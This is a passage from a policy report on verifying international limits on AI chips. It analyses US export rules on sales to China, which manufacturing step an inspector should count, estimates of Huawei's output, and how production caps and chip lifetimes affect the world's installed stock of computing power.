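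Someone would also have to know who the customer is, and the firm that signs the contract may be a reseller or a shell company. CNAS thinks it unrealistic to expect Chinese cloud companies to screen and report customers when the Communist Party does not want them to, especially since Chinese law requires them to assist the military and security services. Operators in third countries are under less pressure, but they have little commercial reason to ask customers many questions.

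### The Diffusion Rule's country allocations

No treaty limits trade in AI chips, but the United States has written numerical limits into its own export rules three times since the start of 2025. The most ambitious of these was the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in the last days of the Biden administration as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, in part because Chinese companies had used subsidiaries elsewhere to buy them. The rule largely exempted close allies and continued to bar exports to China and other embargoed countries. Every other country received an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s at about 15,800 TPP each.

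The allocation was a limit on cumulative imports, so a country could use most of it early and then have to wait. BIS declined to set figures for later years because technology and politics were changing too fast.

The limit had large exceptions. A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. Those chips did not count against the national allocation. A hundred buyers in one country could therefore have imported 170,000 H100s in one year, over three times the country's allocation for the whole period.

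Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* describes separate limits for approved data-centre companies. One type of approval allowed each company to buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips for each country through 2027. Companies from the United States and its close allies could obtain a broader approval, which required them to keep at least three-quarters of their AI computing power within that group of countries and place less than 7% in any single country outside it. BIS therefore limited how companies that build abroad spread their chips across the world, regardless of each host country's total.

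The allocations never bound anyone. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month, after protests from industry and friendly governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

### The 50% rule

Before the January 2026 rule, BIS blocked almost all sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200 by presuming that it would refuse licences. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify.

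The exporter must certify that the total TPP it ships to China and Macau stays below 50% of the total TPP it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. Mayer Brown gives the condition in TPP, while the preamble in the Federal Register describes it as a share of shipments of the same product. The two versions are equivalent for a single model such as the H200, since every unit has the same TPP. Nvidia may sell China just under one H200 for every two it sells for use in the United States.

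BIS published a ratio and no number of chips, so analysts had to estimate one. CNAS began with a figure from the research group Epoch AI, which put Nvidia's sales of H100s, H200s and related chips at 4.3 million by the end of 2025. It judged that two million of these were H200s and assumed that Americans had bought 85% of them:

2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000

Adding AMD's chip brought the total to about 890,000 H200-equivalents.

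That estimate depends on the period over which American sales are counted. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, by IAPS, another Washington think tank, reads the rule as covering all American sales since a model's launch. An annual ratio would have allowed far less, because American buyers had mostly switched to newer chips. If they bought 200,000 H200s in 2026, for example, China could have bought 100,000 that year. IAPS also expected the cumulative allowance to grow by about 150,000 chips a quarter before levelling off, whereas CNAS expected little growth.

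The allowance depends even more on which chips the administration licenses. CNAS counted only the H200 and the MI325X, the two that fall under both the rule and the 25% tariff. If the administration licensed every eligible model, including the H100, the CNAS estimate would rise to 2.3 million. In April, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) wrote in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* that the rule could allow as many as 2 million sales, but they do not show their calculation. At the growth rate IAPS expected, the allowance would have taken almost two years to rise from 900,000 to 2 million, so their higher figure seems more likely to come from a broader or more generous count than from three months of extra sales.

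Even the low estimate is large compared with China's own production. CNAS expected Chinese factories to make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, with a wide margin of error. If China had bought its full allowance of 890,000 in the same year, its chip consumption would have been 1.28 million, more than three times its own output.

The ratio has serious defects as a model for a treaty. It sets no ceiling, because each additional American purchase raises the Chinese allowance. It also counts a chip in an American data centre as American even if a Chinese company rents it. So for every two H200s a cloud company installs in Virginia to serve Chinese customers, Nvidia may ship roughly one more to China.

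An export cap also does little to slow growth in the world's total when factories are already full, because the chips that China does not receive go to other buyers. CNAS quotes TSMC's chief executive as saying that advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand. The rule requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need, but IAPS points out that BIS cannot check this without seeing the manufacturers' order books.

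Beijing has restricted the trade more tightly than the 50% rule does. Chinese officials told companies in January not to buy H200s unless necessary, and trade in the licensed chips was still stalled in September, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). Trump told reporters on 20 November that he wanted China to get only older chips and would not mind if it got none, according to *Trump says only older US chips should go to China* (The News International, 2026).

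### The November 2026 rule on data centres

In November 2026, BIS issued a rule on remote access to bring its controls on renting computing power into line with those on shipping chips, according to a press release from BIS (2026). Since 19 November, an exporter anywhere in the world has needed a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

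Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s, which at 40% utilisation would need roughly four years to repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B. A Chinese retailer can therefore still rent enough computing power to run a customer-service system in Singapore, but a developer that wants to train a frontier model there will need a licensed data centre.

Several provisions deal with obvious ways around the threshold. BIS adds together data centres that share work over a network. A licence can also become necessary after export if the operator starts serving Chinese customers above the limit. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". Exporters now also need licences to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion, though buyers with American headquarters are exempt.

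The threshold measures how much capacity a customer can access, not how long they use it. Seven hundred H100s running all year stay below the threshold but do more than three times as much work as 10,000 rented for a week, which exceed it. A developer could also spread separate jobs over several unconnected sites. The threat of future restrictions has little effect on an operator that does not plan to buy more American chips. Morrison Foerster also considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of past rentals contestable.

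Even so, this rule comes closer than the other two to measuring who benefits, because BIS has moved away from the consumption formula. BIS counts installed capacity by the customer's nationality and uses chip shipments mainly as the point at which it can demand a licence.

### Chip trade as leverage

The United States wrote all three rules to protect its lead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that it should use the same power to obtain an agreement. They start from the premise that China will not accept a deal to pace AI development if the deal leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI progress to encourage a deal that restrains both sides.

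The argument is that China gains little by signing a deal if it can keep catching up without one, but would find a mutual slowdown more attractive if refusing meant losing access to American chips. For the threat to work, losing access has to be painful, and Beijing has to believe that Washington would lift the restrictions once China signed. Rhodium Group's estimate suggests that the loss would be painful in the short run, since full enforcement would roughly halve the computing power available to Chinese firms in 2027.

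The strongest objection is that throttling would push China to make its own chips, which would make the threat much weaker. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), another Washington think tank, points out that China's drive for a domestic AI supply chain began long before the American restrictions, and that Beijing has signalled it will make customers keep using Huawei's products. Beijing's reluctance to let in H200s fits that account. Rhodium projects that under strict enforcement, the American lead in 2030 would be seventeen-fold if Chinese chip production grows slowly but only five-fold if it grows quickly.

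That is a good reason to doubt the leverage will last, but it does not show that there is none now. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by April, whatever their government preferred. Chinese developers say the chip shortage is their main bottleneck, and they go to some trouble to rent computing power abroad. If the United States has a strong bargaining position, it probably rests more on remote access than on H200 licences, and it is stronger in 2026 than it is likely to be in 2030.

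Selling chips in bulk would also use up the leverage. IAPS notes that a buyer who has already received hundreds of thousands of H200s may not need more, so a threat to stop sales might not deter it. To bargain with chips, the US government would have to deliver them in small batches, and only as long as China kept its side of the deal.

The threat could also spoil the talks. A few weeks before Salib and Goldstein, Thorbecke (2026) argued in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that safety talks must stay separate from the economic contest. She cites a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster that warned such talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. A threat to throttle would seem to confirm that warning. The Montreal Protocol paired its pressure on countries outside the treaty with money and extra time to comply for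 developing countries.

If China replaced American chips with its own, the consumption formula would become less useful for checking any deal. Other governments can compare China's import figures with the exporting country's records, but for chips that China makes and installs at home, they would have only what its factories reported.

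## Which manufacturing step to count

An inspector with access to the factories would not have to rely on trade records or a government's own reports. But an AI chip takes months to make and passes through several companies. The total depends on the step at which the inspector counts, since one wafer can end up as ten finished chips or forty.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies supply the parts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, of which six include production tracking, three include factory inspections and two include caps on production.

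### The steps and the companies behind them

The table lists the stages of production in order, from the machines that print circuits to the finished server. Epoch AI estimated most of the volumes from company accounts and analysts' reports, because TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity or its wafer counts for each process.

| Step | Main producers | Recent annual volume | What else the step makes |
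|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines | ASML only | A few dozen | Nearly all advanced chips depend on them |
| Advanced processor wafers | TSMC, about 90% | About 3.8 million in 2025 | Phone and laptop processors, about 90% of the total |
| Good AI dies | TSMC | Perhaps 16 million in 2025 | Nothing |
| HBM stacks | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | $35 billion in 2025, or perhaps 65 to 100 million stacks | Very little |
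| Packaged AI chips | TSMC | About 640,000 packaging wafers in 2025; Nvidia alone sold 4.5 million chips | Some server processors |
| Assembled servers | Foxconn, Quanta, Dell and others | About 80,000 racks for Nvidia's 2026 output | Nothing |

Three of these figures are rough conversions. The die count assumes that a tenth of advanced wafers carry AI chips and that each of those wafers yields 42 good dies. The stack count assumes a price of $15 a gigabyte and 24 to 36 gigabytes per stack. The server count assumes that all 5.9 million chips Nvidia may make in 2026 go into 72-chip racks.

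ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of EUV machines, which print the finest circuits. Each is about the size of a bus, so an inspector could count them by walking through a factory. But a machine works for many years and prints phone processors as well as AI chips. The number of machines in a country therefore indicates its capacity to make chips rather than its actual output.

Chip factories track every batch of wafers by computer. An inspector with access to those records could count wafers exactly and pick out those for AI chips by their photomasks, the templates that carry the circuit pattern. Two or three plants probably make most of the wafers for AI chips, so the job would not take many inspectors. Apple and the plants' other customers might object to outsiders studying their designs.

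The manufacturer then tests every die. An inspector could count the dies that pass, but the manufacturer and its customer decide what counts as passing. For example, designers routinely switch off the faulty parts of a die and sell it as a slower product.

Makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could report each stack as it leaves the plant. Gigabytes would be a better unit than stacks, because the capacity of a stack keeps growing. An H100 has 80 gigabytes in five working stacks, and Nvidia's newer B300 has 288 gigabytes in eight.

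TSMC's packaging method, CoWoS, wires dies and memory together through a thin layer called an interposer. TSMC builds many interposers on one wafer, so the "CoWoS wafers" in industry figures are different from the wafers that processors are made on. An inspector could count finished units at the final test, which shows whether each one works.

Servers are the easiest items to recognise, but many companies assemble them at sites on several continents, and a buyer of loose chips could build its own servers.

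### From a wafer to finished chips

The B300 accounted for 63% of Nvidia's AI chip sales by the end of 2025, which makes it a good example. It joins two processor dies to eight stacks of HBM. Each die is about as large as the H100's, so a wafer again has room for roughly sixty. The conversion is

finished chips = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per chip

Die yield is the share of dies that pass testing, and packaging yield is the share of assembled units that work. Epoch AI puts die yields on advanced processes at 50% to 85%. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's packaging yields are above 98%. At a 70% die yield, a wafer gives 42 good dies, enough for 21 two-die chips, and almost all of those survive packaging.

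For 100,000 wafers, the total changes as follows:

| Die yield | Dies per chip | Good dies | Finished chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 3.0 million | 1.47 million |
| 70% | 2 | 4.2 million | 2.06 million |
| 85% | 2 | 5.1 million | 2.50 million |
| 70% | 1 | 4.2 million | 4.12 million |
| 70% | 4 | 4.2 million | 1.03 million |

A manufacturer under a cap on wafers could make 70% more chips by raising its die yield from 50% to 85%. A cap on good dies would prevent this, but it would depend on honest test results. Suppose a manufacturer processes 100,000 wafers, gets a yield of 70% and reports 60%. It would then have 600,000 undeclared dies, enough for nearly 300,000 B300s. It would need about 2.4 million stacks of HBM to finish them, so an inspector who also had the memory makers' sales records might detect the false report.

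Yield also depends on the size of the die. Defects fall on a wafer more or less at random, and a large die is more likely to catch one. In the simplest model, with D defects per square millimetre and a die of area A,

die yield = e^(−D × A)

In its 2026 study of Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, Epoch AI illustrates how the share of working dies falls as dies get larger. If 70% of 137-square-millimetre dies work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies will work at the same defect density.

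Huawei has moved to smaller dies, which increase the number of working chips per wafer. Its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 2026 Ascend 950 uses two of about 400. A wafer holds roughly 77 of the larger dies or 137 of the smaller. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, yield would rise from 18% to 35%, and a wafer would produce 24 chips instead of 7. Real yields are probably higher, since designers can switch off faulty parts, and the new chip has somewhat less computing power. Still, a cap on wafers would not have prevented most of that increase.

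A treaty would also need to define "chip", because the word can mean a die or a package. Nvidia announced its next rack as the NVL144, counting dies, and later renamed it the NVL72, counting packages. The same change of wording could double or halve a treaty's limit on "chips". Packages also differ in computing power. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's 5.9 million chips in 2026 to equal 23 million H100s and Huawei's 1.5 million to equal 880,000. That is about 3.9 H100-equivalents per Nvidia chip and 0.6 per Huawei chip, so an inspector would have to record the model of each package.

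The output of a packaging wafer is no more constant than that of a processor wafer. TSMC plans to increase the largest package it can build from 5.5 times the maximum die size in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. If customers used the largest size in both years, a packaging wafer would hold fewer than half as many packages in 2028 as in 2026, although each would be far more powerful.

### Wafers for phones and dies in storage

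In 2025 the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used about 10% of the world's advanced processor wafers. Epoch AI gets 12% in a separate calculation that shifts the period to when that year's chips were in the factory. Apple alone probably used more wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometre processes than all four together.

Total wafer output is a poor quantity to limit. If the Parties cut it by 10%, TSMC could take the whole cut from phone processors and make as many AI chips as before. To be sure of halving AI chip production through a general wafer cap, the Parties would have to shut down nearly the whole industry. A cap on AI wafers alone would avoid this, but inspectors would have to classify every design in the factory.

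Dies cause a different problem because a company can store tested dies for years and package them when memory becomes available. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) describes such "die banks" as part of Huawei's supply. The nearly three million dies that TSMC made for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, through the front company described in the previous section, went into many of the chips that Huawei finished later. An inspector who counted wafers in Chinese factories in 2025 would have missed those dies.

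Firms can stockpile memory in the same way. Chinese firms acquired about 13 million HBM stacks in late 2024, before American export controls on HBM took effect. At eight stacks per Ascend 910C, that is enough for about 1.6 million chips before losses. The effect was visible in Epoch AI's accounts, where the share of world HBM that it could not trace to the four American designers fell from 36% in the last quarter of 2024 to 15% in the next. Buyers would have the same reason to stockpile while diplomats negotiated a treaty, so the Parties would need an inventory of dies and memory on the day the treaty took effect.

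The choice of step also affects the year in which a chip is counted, because manufacturing takes months. JP Morgan estimates reported by Tom's Hardware suggest that a wafer takes about three months to become a packaged chip at TSMC and about eight months at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Most wafers SMIC starts after April therefore become chips the following year.

### Why memory and packaging ran short

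A manufacturer can finish only as many chips as its scarcest part allows. Ignoring losses in packaging,

finished chips = the smallest of (good dies ÷ dies per chip), (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and (places on the packaging line)

Packaging was the scarcest input at first. The four American designers used 98% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded quickly, and their share fell to about 85% for the rest of 2025. HBM became scarce over the same period. The four used about two-thirds of the world's supply in 2024 and 97% in the last quarter of 2025, mainly because newer chips carry more memory. A B300 has 3.6 times as much as an H100. Epoch AI estimates that HBM made up 63% of what these companies spent on chip components by the end of 2025.

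In 2026, several manufacturing steps were short of capacity at once. Wang (2026) reports in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* that TSMC's chief executive called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that TSMC's two most advanced processes were also short by September.

A count at the scarcest step tracks finished output most closely, because little surplus builds up there. But the scarcest step has changed within a single year, and a treaty cannot easily move its limit each time. A better reason to count HBM or CoWoS packaging is that AI chips use nearly all of both. In 2025 the four designers took about 90% of HBM by value and 87% of CoWoS capacity, and some of the rest probably went into other companies' AI chips.

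Packaging may become less specific to AI accelerators. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that AI agents will increase demand for processors and raise AMD's use of CoWoS in 2027. If many of those processors are general-purpose, an inspector will have to check what each packaging wafer carries.

### Ways around each count

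Huawei has already shown how to avoid a limit on HBM. Its Ascend 950PR probably uses a cheaper, slower type of memory similar to that in phones. The chip suits the stage when a model reads a user's prompt, which requires a lot of calculation but moves relatively little data. Huawei plans to ship 750,000 of them in 2026, half of Epoch AI's estimate of its total output. An inspector who counted only HBM would miss all of them. Nvidia sells a comparable product without HBM, the RTX Pro 6000, so companies outside China have this option too.

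The 950PR's slower memory moves data at half the speed of the 910C's, which makes the chip worse at producing long answers. A limit on HBM would still restrain some uses, and developers would look for model designs that depend less on memory speed.

A country could get around a count of EUV machines or of the most advanced wafers by making AI chips with older processes. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has no EUV machines and makes Huawei's dies with an earlier kind of lithography. SMIC fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC's leading process does, and its yields are lower. A treaty that counted only wafers from TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre processes, the ones in Epoch AI's data, would miss all of SMIC's AI chips.

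Koopmanschap and Barten find no alternative to TSMC's packaging at comparable scale or yield, but AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) reports that Nvidia and the cloud companies are turning to Amkor and UMC, and Intel offers its own method, EMIB. China also has large packaging companies, including JCET and Tongfu. A treaty that named CoWoS in its definition would give all of these TSMC competitors an advantage.

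China's separate supply chain is the hardest case, because it affects every step. Huawei, Cambricon and others design chips, SMIC makes the processors, and CXMT is starting to make HBM. Cambricon is aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Inspectors in Taiwan and South Korea would see none of this production, so a limit on world output would need inspectors in China too.

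The packaged chip is the best thing to count, if the treaty defines it by computing speed and not by type of memory, process or packaging. A 950PR would then count like any other chip. Records of dies and HBM would still be a useful check, since a plant that took in parts for a million chips and reported 700,000 would have to explain where the rest went. But counting this late would let a Party hoard unfinished parts and package them quickly after leaving the agreement.

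### How well outsiders can count Huawei's chips

Huawei's output is a useful test of what foreign governments could learn without inspectors, because many analysts have tried to estimate it. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, reports that the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000 from Huawei alone. The Decoder reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis projected 805,000.

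Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, according to people familiar with the matter cited by The Japan Times. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reports a further 100,000 of a new chip with four dies. 3DTested cites a JP Morgan forecast of how many dies Chinese factories will produce.

| Estimate by | Year | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
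| US Commerce Department | 2025 | Chips, all of China | 200,000 |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 2025 | Huawei chips | 300,000–400,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 2025 | Huawei chips | 805,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | Huawei chips | 800,000 |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 2026 | Huawei chips | 700,000 |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 2026 | Huawei dies | Up to 1.6 million |
| JP Morgan | 2026 | Huawei dies made in China | 800,000–850,000 |
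| Epoch AI | 2026 | Huawei chips | 1.5 million |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The planned 700,000 chips and 1.6 million dies describe the same production, since 600,000 chips with two dies each and 100,000 with four use 1.6 million dies. ComSoc Techblog explains that the die figure also includes dies already in Huawei's inventory and relies on the company's own guesses about yield. JP Morgan counts only dies from Chinese factories.

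Even after these corrections, the estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four. McGuire used 800,000 as a deliberately aggressive assumption, and it is now Epoch AI's central estimate. If a treaty had capped Huawei at a million chips in 2026, Huawei would be 30% under the limit by one estimate in the table and 50% over it by another.

The source of Huawei's memory is just as unclear. Epoch AI assumes that Chinese-made HBM will supply about 240,000 chips in 2026, and it calls its estimate of smuggled HBM highly speculative. In *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, Downing (2026) wrote in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping its own HBM from a supplier it had not named.

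These errors matter less for a world total. On Epoch AI's figures, Huawei will make less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and no more than 6% at the upper end of the uncertainty range. A treaty that limited only global production could therefore work for now with a bad estimate of China's share, but one that set separate limits for the United States and China would need a good estimate.

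### Output and factory capacity

A freeze on capacity instead of output would leave packaging companies room to increase production, as with Europe's CFC makers. In the packaging companies' case, this is because their capacity rises during the year.

TSMC could package about 70,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2025. AsiaAI.FYI puts the figure at 130,000 for the end of 2026 and reports plans for 260,000 by 2028. If capacity rose steadily through 2026, TSMC could package about 1.2 million wafers that year, an average of 100,000 a month. Freezing capacity at the December 2026 level would allow 1.56 million wafers in 2027, 30% more than in 2026, without any new machines.

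Negotiators would also have to decide how to treat machines on order. Packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). The Montreal Protocol let the Soviet Union count factories already under construction, and chipmakers would surely ask for the same.

Capacity is a useful quantity to limit because new factories and large machines are hard to hide, and the machines' delivery time gives other Parties some warning. A limit on output leaves the factories in place, so a Party running its plants at half speed could double production soon after it withdrew. Negotiators who worry about this kind of breakout would want to limit capacity, while those who want to slow the growth of computing power need a limit on output.

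Memory makers can also switch wafers from ordinary memory to HBM if they have the stacking equipment. Epoch AI expects HBM to grow from 9% of CXMT's memory wafers in 2026 to more than 30% in 2030. A limit on HBM capacity would have to cover the stacking equipment, because the same wafer lines could make either kind of memory.

### Why equipment sales get stricter treatment

Some AI treaty drafters would presume approval for sales of AI chips between Parties, but not for sales of chip-making equipment. Chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, while the equipment can keep producing new ones for much longer. The drafters worry that a country could join, build a chip industry with imported machines and then leave.

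A country that buys 100,000 B300s gets only those chips, but one that buys the equipment to make 5,000 advanced wafers a month can produce about 1.2 million B300s a year, assuming the 70% yield used above and enough memory and packaging. This comparison overstates the equipment buyer's advantage, because a new factory takes years to build and needs foreign spare parts and materials, which sellers could cut off. Sellers have no similar leverage over chips they have already delivered.

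China's experience supports the stricter treatment. McGuire attributes SMIC's failure to move beyond 7-nanometre technology to American and allied controls on equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten would by default deny transfers of chip-making equipment outside the monitored system, and would stop production at any factory that inspectors cannot track. They consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today because of its size and complexity, though they expect this to change if dangerous AI comes to need much less computing power.

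Current controls cover some machines much better than others. American rules don't cover most tools for bonding one chip on top of another, and China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these tools, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Huawei plans to use this kind of bonding from 2030 to fit more transistors into its AI chips despite its older manufacturing process. A treaty that restricted only lithography would still allow this.

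It would be hard to persuade China to accept the stricter rule, because the rule would let it buy chips but keep it dependent on foreign factories, a dependence it has spent years trying to end. Negotiators might have to allow some sales of chipmaking equipment on condition that inspectors work in the new plants from the start.

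## Annual production caps and the ageing of chips

A cap on annual production limits new chips but leaves existing ones in place. Its effect on the installed stock therefore depends on how quickly old chips leave service.

### A constant retirement rate

Suppose that factories make P chips every year, that all of them enter service, and that owners retire a constant share d of the stock each year. The identity for the installed stock then becomes

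S(t+1) = S(t) + P − d × S(t)

The stock stops changing when production equals retirements, which happens at P/d. The gap between the stock and that level shrinks by the same share each year:

S(t) − P/d = (1 − d)^t × (S(0) − P/d)

If the world had 20 million chips and owners retired 20% of them each year, a production cap of 4 million chips a year would replace the 4 million retired and keep the stock level. A cap of 2 million would eventually halve the stock to 10 million, where the 20% retired each year would equal the 2 million produced. The stock would fall to 18 million after one year, 16.4 million after two and 15.1 million after three, about halfway to 10 million. After ten years it would still be about 11 million.

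A stricter cap lowers the final level, but the time to close half the gap depends only on the retirement rate, d. It is 3.1 years when d is 20%, 6.6 years at 10% and 13.5 years at 5%. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an Nvidia chip at three to six years. If that corresponds to a retirement rate of 17% to 33%, half the gap closes in roughly two to four years.

### A fixed life after rapid growth

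Under a constant retirement rate, a new chip is as likely to retire this year as an old one. Suppose instead that every chip works for exactly five years, and that factories made 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 million chips in the last five years. The stock is 31 million, and more than half of it is less than a year old. The table shows the stock, in millions, under four levels of future output.

| Annual output from now on | Now | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
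|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps doubling | 31 | 62 | 124 | 248 | 496 | 992 |
| Frozen at 16 | 31 | 46 | 60 | 72 | 80 | 80 |
| Halved to 8 | 31 | 38 | 44 | 48 | 48 | 40 |
| Stopped | 31 | 30 | 28 | 24 | 16 | 0 |

If production stops completely, 77% of the chips remain after three years and 52% after four. Had factories made the same number every year, only 40% and 20% would remain. Rapid growth makes the difference, because it leaves few old chips to retire. If output grew by a factor g each year and chips last L years, the share that remains k years after a stop is

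(g^L − g^k) ÷ (g^L − 1)

Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* reports that the world's AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, faster than doubling each year. At that growth rate, if chips last five years, 91% of the computing power would remain three years after the last factory closed, and 70% after four.

A freeze on output, the Montreal Protocol's first step for CFCs, would let the stock in the example grow from 31 million to 80 million. If output were halved, the stock would still rise by more than 50% before it fell to 40 million and settled there.

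Real figures give a similar result. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites Epoch AI's estimate that the leading chip designers have sold 20 million H100-equivalents in total. Nvidia alone may add 23 million in 2026, according to the forecast in the previous section, so the stock will probably be around 40 million at the end of that year. If the Parties froze annual output at 23 million and owners retired 20% of installed chips each year, the stock would grow towards 115 million, nearly three times as much.

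A production cap is slow to shrink the stock, but it reduces growth from the first year. In the first row of the table, the stock after three years of frozen output is 72 million, whereas continued doubling would have made it 248 million. That may satisfy negotiators who want to slow the build-up of computing power, but it won't satisfy those who think today's stock is already dangerous.

### How often chips fail

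All of this depends on the retirement rate, and people who argue about how long chips last often mean different things. A chip's physical life ends when it breaks beyond repair. Its economic life ends when running it no longer pays. Its accounting life is the period over which its owner chooses to spread the purchase price in the company's books.

The most quoted figure for chip failures comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. In 54 days Meta recorded 148 stoppages from faulty chips and 72 from their high-bandwidth memory, or about nine stoppages a year for every hundred chips. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, points out that people repeat this as a 9% failure rate, although Meta counted interruptions to the job and a restart fixes many memory errors.

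Later reports from large clusters have the same limitation. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes another Meta job, on about 32,000 chips, that had 2.3 interruptions a day per thousand servers, or roughly one per server every 14 months. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. But a single bad machine can interrupt a job repeatedly. Engineers traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven machines.

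Estimates of the share of failures that need only a restart vary widely. *Leto* (2026) cites 22.7% across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, and 73% in a separate study of 256 chips. The remaining failures needed at least a reset, though not necessarily a new chip.

Counts of replaced chips are rarer and much lower. Zeoli reports that operators of Delta, a computer at the University of Illinois, replaced 0.36% of its A100s and 0.82% of its H100s a year. Those rates are based on only six replacements, about two of them H100s, so the true H100 rate could easily be two or three times as high. Delta's chips were also used much less heavily than those in a commercial training cluster. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports average utilisation of about 51% for the A100s and 20% for the H100s, which were still new.

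Some evidence suggests that older chips can remain reliable. For *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster from 128 second-hand Nvidia V100s, a 2017 model, and ran it for a year. They recorded 58 incidents, of which 50 needed only a reset. Five processors, two network cards and one V100 failed permanently. The researchers had stress-tested the chips beforehand and rejected weak ones, so a random batch would probably do worse.

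The main evidence on the other side is IBM's report, cited in *ReviveMoE* (2026), of hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, with many failures requiring repair by the vendor. Without repairs, IBM would have lost between a fifth and nearly half of its hardware in a year. Newer chips may also be more fragile. In a study cited in *Leto*, H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors as A100s, though A100s also have less memory.

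The best guess seems to be that 1% or 2% of chips fail permanently each year in their first several years, if owners repair those that can be repaired. At 2%, the number of installed chips under an annual production cap would take over thirty years to get halfway to its final level. Chips would presumably wear out before then, but nobody has run a modern AI chip long enough to know when. Most owners retire chips for economic reasons, so a model based only on failures would give a badly wrong estimate of a cap's effect.

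### When running an old chip stops paying

Cloud companies have generally retired chips that still worked. Google shut down its last servers with P100s in September 2026, ten years after Nvidia launched the chip, and Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 eight years after its launch. According to Zeoli, chip failure was not the reason in either case.

A chip's owner will keep it as long as it earns more than it costs to run, unless a newer chip could make better use of the same space and power. For example, Amazon rented out A100s for $4.10 an hour in 2020. Six years later, renting one cost between $1.02 and $1.58 an hour, a fall of about 18% a year. Zeoli puts the cash cost of running an A100 at about 40 cents an hour, most of it for space in a data centre and 5 cents for power. If rents keep falling at the same rate, an A100 will cover its running costs for another five to seven years, until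 it is 11 to 13 years old.

The H100's rental price fell faster and then partly recovered. It was above $8 an hour in mid-2023, and one-year contracts reached a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025. By March 2026 they had risen to $2.35 because demand for computing power had outgrown supply.

A chip that leaves one data centre may also go into use in another. Cao and colleagues say that large data centres typically phase chips out after about three years, which puts millions on the second-hand market. V100s that cost $10,000 at launch now sell for about $60 in bulk. The model's retirement rate has to exclude these resold chips, since they remain part of the world's stock. A regulator who mistook the three-year replacement cycle for a chip's lifetime would expect a cap to work much sooner than it would.

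### Depreciation and the dispute over it

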